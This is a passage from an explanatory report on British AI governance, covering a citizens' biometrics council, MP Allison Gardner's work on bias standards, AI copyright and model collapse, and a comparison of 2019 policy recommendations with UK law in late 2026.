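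As a precaution, the institute included a senior Metropolitan Police official and a representative of Yoti, a company that sells identity checks, in the oversight group. A separate firm evaluated the process, and the report keeps the members' own words apart from Peppin's analysis so readers can see where the two differ. These safeguards are good against crude bias but weaker against a narrow question, because members who spend months deciding what is "OK" about biometrics may never ask whether the police should spend the money on something else.

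The small number of participants is a separate problem. Peppin accepts that 50 people can never be statistically representative and argues that they should instead reflect the range of views in the population. The council offers some support for this, since the Bristol and Manchester groups met separately and raised much the same themes. But both groups had the same organisers and programme, so their agreement is better evidence about the effect of who took part than about the effect of the framing. Even a carefully mixed group can neglect some members' concerns. LGBTQI+ participants felt that the discussion had concentrated on racial injustice, with less said about prejudice against gay and transgender people.

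Nobody elected the panel members either, and voters cannot remove them. Patel, who was a local councillor for eight years, has generally worked on panels that only advise. This answers the complaint that unelected panels are undemocratic, but it also makes them easy to ignore.

### Whether anyone has to listen

Denmark once had a partial solution in its Board of Technology, which had a legal duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technologies. The board's citizens' panels reported directly to parliament. Panels on food irradiation and genetic modification advised against public funding, and parliament agreed. Despite the board's legal footing, Denmark abolished it by law in 2011.

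British panels have usually had less than this. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI Forging Shared Frameworks for Action* describes such projects as often "ad hoc and marginal". In Connected by Data's *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI* (2026), a delegate to that year's AI Impact Summit guesses that direct testimony from people affected by AI made up less than 1% of the content. A symposium a few days earlier included more than 90 presentations on such work, so the research evidently exists, but politicians and companies hear little of it.

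The biometrics council did better than most. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* says that the ICO and the institute brought members back in November 2022 to ask about the ICO's plans for regulating biometric data. Members thought the regulator had made a good start but needed to work on enforcement and might need help from new laws, according to Biometric Update's *UK Citizen's Biometrics Council says ICO guidance is a step*. The council's main requests are hard to dismiss as naive because a specialist lawyer made them too. Biometric Update's *Ryder review calls for biometrics regulation through new comprehensive legislation* reports that Matthew Ryder, a barrister who led a separate legal review for the institute, had also asked for new legislation and a regulator.

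Parliament was slower to respond. One group of the council's members had hoped for a "Biometrics Act 2020". Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that in May 2025 Britain still had no single law on biometrics, only a patchwork of legislation that left it unclear whether some uses were lawful. Meanwhile, police forces were using live facial recognition in public places. Rules for the police alone would meet only part of the council's request, because its members also worried about what a shop or gym might do with a scan of their faces.

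## Allison Gardner: from AI standards to Parliament

Allison Gardner, who founded Women Leading in AI with Bartoletti, won a seat in the House of Commons in 2024 after working for several years on technical standards for how developers should check a system for bias. She can now vote on new laws, which the members of the biometrics council could only ask Parliament to pass. She thinks guidelines are not enough and wants enforceable rules.

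### From protein data to technical standards

Gardner, a former secondary school teacher, completed a doctorate in bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data, at the University of Manchester in 2016. She studied mutations linked to amyloid, the protein clumps that build up in Alzheimer's and some other diseases. In *Creative Industries* (2025), a Commons debate, she told MPs that she had used a small, high-quality dataset instead of collecting all the relevant data she could find. The dataset might have been too small to produce a reliable model, and she could have failed her doctorate as a result. The model worked better than she expected, and she has believed ever since that the quality of data matters more than the quantity.

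Gardner taught bioinformatics and ran a degree apprenticeship in data science at Keele University. She has also been a senior scientific adviser on AI at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for.

Good data alone does not make a system safe. In a talk for Response-ability.tech, Gardner discussed the choices that remain once developers have a working model, such as where to set a decision threshold. Suppose a hospital's model scores every scan for the risk of cancer. Somebody has to choose the score at which a doctor takes a second look. A higher threshold will miss more cancers, and a lower one will send more healthy people for tests, so two hospitals could get very different results from the same model. She also warned that clinicians who rely on such systems may lose their skills.

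Her main work on standards was for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. She was one of many contributors to P7003, its project on algorithmic bias. She also worked on AI standards with the International Organization for Standardization and its British counterpart, BSI, according to *Allison Gardner*, a profile by ForHumanity, a non-profit that develops audits for AI.

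The IEEE published the finished standard in January 2025. A developer who follows it first writes down what the system is for, whom it may affect and which differences in treatment would be justified. The developer then checks whether the data represents those people, tests the system for unjustified differences, and states the conditions under which the results hold. The checks continue after release, because the people who use a system may differ from those in the test. The developer keeps a running record of all this, called the "bias profile", for anyone who later reviews the system. Under the standard, the developers of Amazon's recruitment program would have had to consider before training that most of their CVs came from men.

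P7003 thus provides practical steps for the algorithmic impact assessments that the network wanted to make compulsory. But it is voluntary and sets no limit on acceptable bias. A company could follow every step, find that its system turned down far more women than men, and record its reasons for thinking this acceptable. Stopping the company would still require someone with authority over it to read the record and disagree.

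### A mark for government AI

In August 2020 the British government abandoned an algorithm that had graded pupils whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Gardner argued in *Don't write off algorithms*, an article for The Conversation, that the outcry should not put public bodies off AI altogether. National Grid was using it to inspect 7,200 miles of power lines. The agency that oversees vehicle tests had used it to identify garages that might be performing badly, and had cut its enforcement visits by half. She considered these uses low-risk because they did not directly decide anything about an individual. She thought the technology was not yet good enough for grades and visas.

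She accepted that new laws could help, but said they moved slowly and attracted heavy lobbying. In the meantime she wanted "quicker nudges", and put forward the network's proposal for an AI Infomark. Any website, app or document connected with a government service that used AI would carry the mark, with a link to information about how the system worked and its risks. The mark itself would only disclose that AI was in use, so it was a more modest idea than the Certificate of Fairness in the 2019 recommendations, which would have shown that a system had passed a test.

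Gardner hoped that public awareness would push the government to take more care, and the exam grades are good evidence that awareness can do this. But they were an unusually easy case, because pupils knew that an algorithm had been used and could compare its grade with the one their teacher had expected. Someone refused a visa has no second result to compare, and may not know anyone else in the same position. With the mark, that person would have a reason to ask questions, but no power to get the decision changed.

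In 2022 Gardner published the article "Responsibility, Recourse, and Redress" in an IEEE magazine. In AI ethics, responsibility usually means that an identifiable person or organisation is accountable for a system. Recourse is a way to contest the system's result, and redress is compensation or another remedy when the result was wrong. The Infomark would have helped mainly with recourse, by showing people that there was something to contest.

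The government's nearest equivalent to the Infomark is now a public register, in which departments must describe the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. There is no evidence that the idea came from the network. People also have to look for the register, whereas the Infomark would have appeared on the service itself.

### Stoke-on-Trent South

Gardner won Stoke-on-Trent South for Labour in July 2024, taking it from the Conservative Jack Brereton by 627 votes. Beyond the Vote's *Allison Gardner* gives her total as 14,221, or 34.7% of the vote. That October she joined the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a select committee of backbench MPs. Beyond the Vote's *Commons Select Committee* describes its job as examining the science department's spending, administration and policy. The committee can call witnesses, demand documents and publish recommendations,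 and the government normally replies within two months. It cannot change the law or make a minister accept its advice.

She also became co-chair of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, a much weaker body. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* explains that such groups are informal and have "no official status within Parliament". They can hold meetings and publish papers, but nobody has to turn up or reply. In Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, the group's secretariat offers industry and academics a chance to take part in policymaking. This makes the group useful for meeting people who know the technology, and convenient for companies that want to influence the rules.

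By December 2026 she no longer held the first of these roles. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. Its duties went to the Cabinet Office, the business department and the culture department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The committee continued as the Science and Technology Committee, but Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reports that its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science. Parliament's record of her membership ends on 11 November 2026. It is not clear why she left. She is probably still co-chair of the all-party group, as she was in June, when its brochure, APPG AI (2026), named her alongside Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who spoke at the launch of the 2019 recommendations.

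Gardner has used her seat to support AI investment as well as to criticise the industry. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Gardner* records that in January 2025 she asked ministers about AI investment for Stoke-on-Trent and offered a site for an "AI growth zone". In March 2026 she welcomed a £500 million government fund for British AI, then asked who would receive the money and how the results would be audited. In her speech in *Technology Sovereignty Debate*, she also warned against "being dazzled by big promises with big tech".

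### The copyright dispute

Her most detailed campaign in Parliament has been about copyright. Text and data mining uses software to look for patterns in large collections of material, which usually requires making copies. British law already has an exception for non-commercial research, which the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) describes. Researchers with lawful access to a work can copy it for analysis without asking the owner again.

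In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception that would cover commercial AI, letting companies train models on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. Copyright normally requires a company to get permission before copying a work. A novelist who had never heard of the exception would have given up control by doing nothing. Even if she had opted out on her own website, someone else might have posted the book elsewhere.

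Gardner opposed the plan in the January 2025 debate. She compared Britain's creative work to a gold reserve and said no sensible country would give it away in the hope that the miners would invest there. She wanted developers to seek a licence, possibly with an exemption for academic research, and to disclose their data in a form that artists and regulators could use. She has since supported a private member's bill that would require bot operators to identify themselves when they copy material from British websites.

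Her interest was local as well as professional. Gareth Snell, a fellow Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent, said in the same debate that about 4,000 jobs in the city were directly linked to the creative sector, which includes its potteries.

The case for the exception is partly practical. A large model learns from the work of millions of people, and no company could negotiate with each of them. If Britain insists on licences, developers can train in countries that do not. Collective licensing, in which one organisation grants permission for many creators, would ease the first problem. Gardner's answer to the second was to apply British copyright rules to every generative model marketed in Britain, wherever it was trained.

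A current court case shows why that would matter. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, and largely lost in the High Court in 2025. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot settle whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial after failing to show that the training happened there.

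Gardner also told MPs, "I reject the notion that regulation inhibits innovation." She based this on her experience as a researcher, but it is too strong as a general claim. Google could pay for licences more easily than a start-up could, and Gardner wants small British firms to grow. Her argument that good rules can make people willing to use a product is stronger. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

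### The vote and what followed

In 2025 members of the House of Lords tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI developers disclose their use of copyrighted material. Ministers rejected their amendment 49F, as Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) describes. Gardner had asked for much the same thing in January, so the votes were awkward for her as a Labour MP. It is not clear how she voted, even from her speeches, because backbenchers often criticise a bill and then vote with their party. The Bill became law that June without the disclosure duty, though ministers had to promise a report on copyright and AI.

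In March 2026 the government said only that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It put nothing in its place, so the old law still applies and people still disagree about what it permits. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) therefore overstates the change a little by using the word "scrapped". Its headline mentions the opposition of Paul McCartney and Elton John, and many other people campaigned against the plan. Nobody appears to have credited Gardner with the government's change of position.

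Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which got more than 10,000 signatures, asked for the disclosure duty again. In August the government replied that it would look at "best practice" on transparency. By October it was unclear which department was now responsible, so Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask (*AI and copyright*, 2026).

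### Would unlicensed training lead to model collapse?

Gardner argued that free access to creative work would eventually damage AI itself. If artists and writers lost control of what they made, some would give up, leaving less new human work for training models. Developers would then train models on the output of other models, and the models would get steadily worse. Researchers call this model collapse, and in May 2025 Gardner described it as a "reductive spiral into mediocrity".

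Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect experimentally in a 2024 paper in Nature. They fine-tuned a language model on human text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the cycle. Each model slightly under-represented unusual material, and the errors accumulated until later generations produced nonsense. But the damage was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

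Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), tested what happens when synthetic data is added to human data instead of replacing it. Models of text, images and molecules all avoided collapse. Adding data is closer to real conditions than replacing it, because old books and articles remain available when chatbots write new ones. However, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew, at least in the settings they studied.

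These experiments bear only on the last step of Gardner's argument. They did not test licensing, and the earlier steps depend on how creators and companies respond to money. Licence fees might pay for more human work, but expensive licences might also push developers towards synthetic data, the outcome she wanted to avoid. Her doctoral work has limited relevance because a model that predicts one property of proteins needs far less varied training data than one that has to write about anything.

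She also told MPs that developers could run out of public human text "next year", meaning 2026, the earliest date in a forecast that ran to 2032. Late in 2026 there was little sign of collapse, and *Guardrails for growth* set out MPs' concern that the most capable models were advancing too fast. The claim that developers should pay for what they use is easier to defend without the prediction, because if taking someone's work without permission is unfair, it is unfair whether or not models get worse.

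### Labels, voices and faces

Gardner wants people to be able to tell when AI has made something. In February 2025 she asked a witness how labels would work technically and how they would look to the public. That July she called for "clear, enforceable standards and penalties". Penalties would give large companies a reason to label what their products make. They would do less to stop anonymous fraudsters, who can remove labels or use models that never add them. People might then trust unlabelled fakes more.

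She told the technology secretary in committee that "people should have rights to their own voice and their own image". British law has no general right of this kind. Copyright protects a recording of a singer but not the sound of her voice, so a company that trains a model to imitate her may not have copied anything she owns. The 2025 Act made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. For other uses, the government promised a consultation on digital replicas in summer 2026. Dinenage was still asking in October when it would start and what had happened to a planned taskforce on labelling.

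### The 2019 recommendations and the law in 2026

Seven years after Women Leading in AI asked for binding rules, Parliament had adopted few of them.

| What the network asked for in 2019 | British law in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A regulator to audit algorithms, investigate complaints and issue fines | Several regulators with powers over parts of the field, none in charge of AI |
| Checks before use, as with medicines | No general requirement, though some sectors, such as medical devices, have their own |
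| Compulsory algorithmic impact assessments | No general duty, but data protection law requires an assessment for high-risk uses of personal data |
| A Certificate of Fairness, with reduced liability for holders | No such scheme |
| Notice and explanation when a public body uses a machine to decide | Partly in place, through data protection law and the register of government algorithms |
| Duties on employers to report AI's effects, retrain staff and pay into a skills fund | No duties specific to AI |

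The 2025 Act lets organisations make a wider range of important decisions entirely by machine, but they must tell the person affected and let them challenge the result and have a human reconsider it. These safeguards apply only where no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Before relying on them, an applicant may therefore have to find out whether an official thought about the machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

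In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. After ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the committee called the law "patchy and confused". It found that people harmed by AI could have no way to get redress, partly because no single body co-ordinates the regulators. It recommended a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, strong sanctions and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The Bill and the regulator are close to what the network asked for in 2019, but many other people had asked for them too, and there is no evidence that the committee took the idea from the network.

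The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations may lack both the knowledge and the money to prevent harm. This is a problem for Bartoletti's principle of non-delegable responsibility, which she wrote for deployers. A council that buys a biased system should answer to the people it turns away, but it cannot retrain the model. The committee wanted responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and that will often be the developer.

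*Guardrails for growth* followed in November and deals with the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for their safety. The government's AI Security Institute tests them, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The MPs identified ten gaps, including the lack of any duty to produce safety evidence before release, any compulsory incident reporting and any power to halt deployment. Medicines regulation includes all three, so the committee came close to the network's most ambitious idea, though for a kind of system that hardly existed in 2019. Gardner is not a member of the committee, which now examines the department with much of the responsibility for AI.

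Neither committee can pass laws. Ministers were expected to introduce an AI Bill by mid-2026, but the human rights committee was still asking for one in September. Until there is a law and a regulator to enforce it, anyone with a complaint about an algorithm has to work out which existing regulator might handle it.
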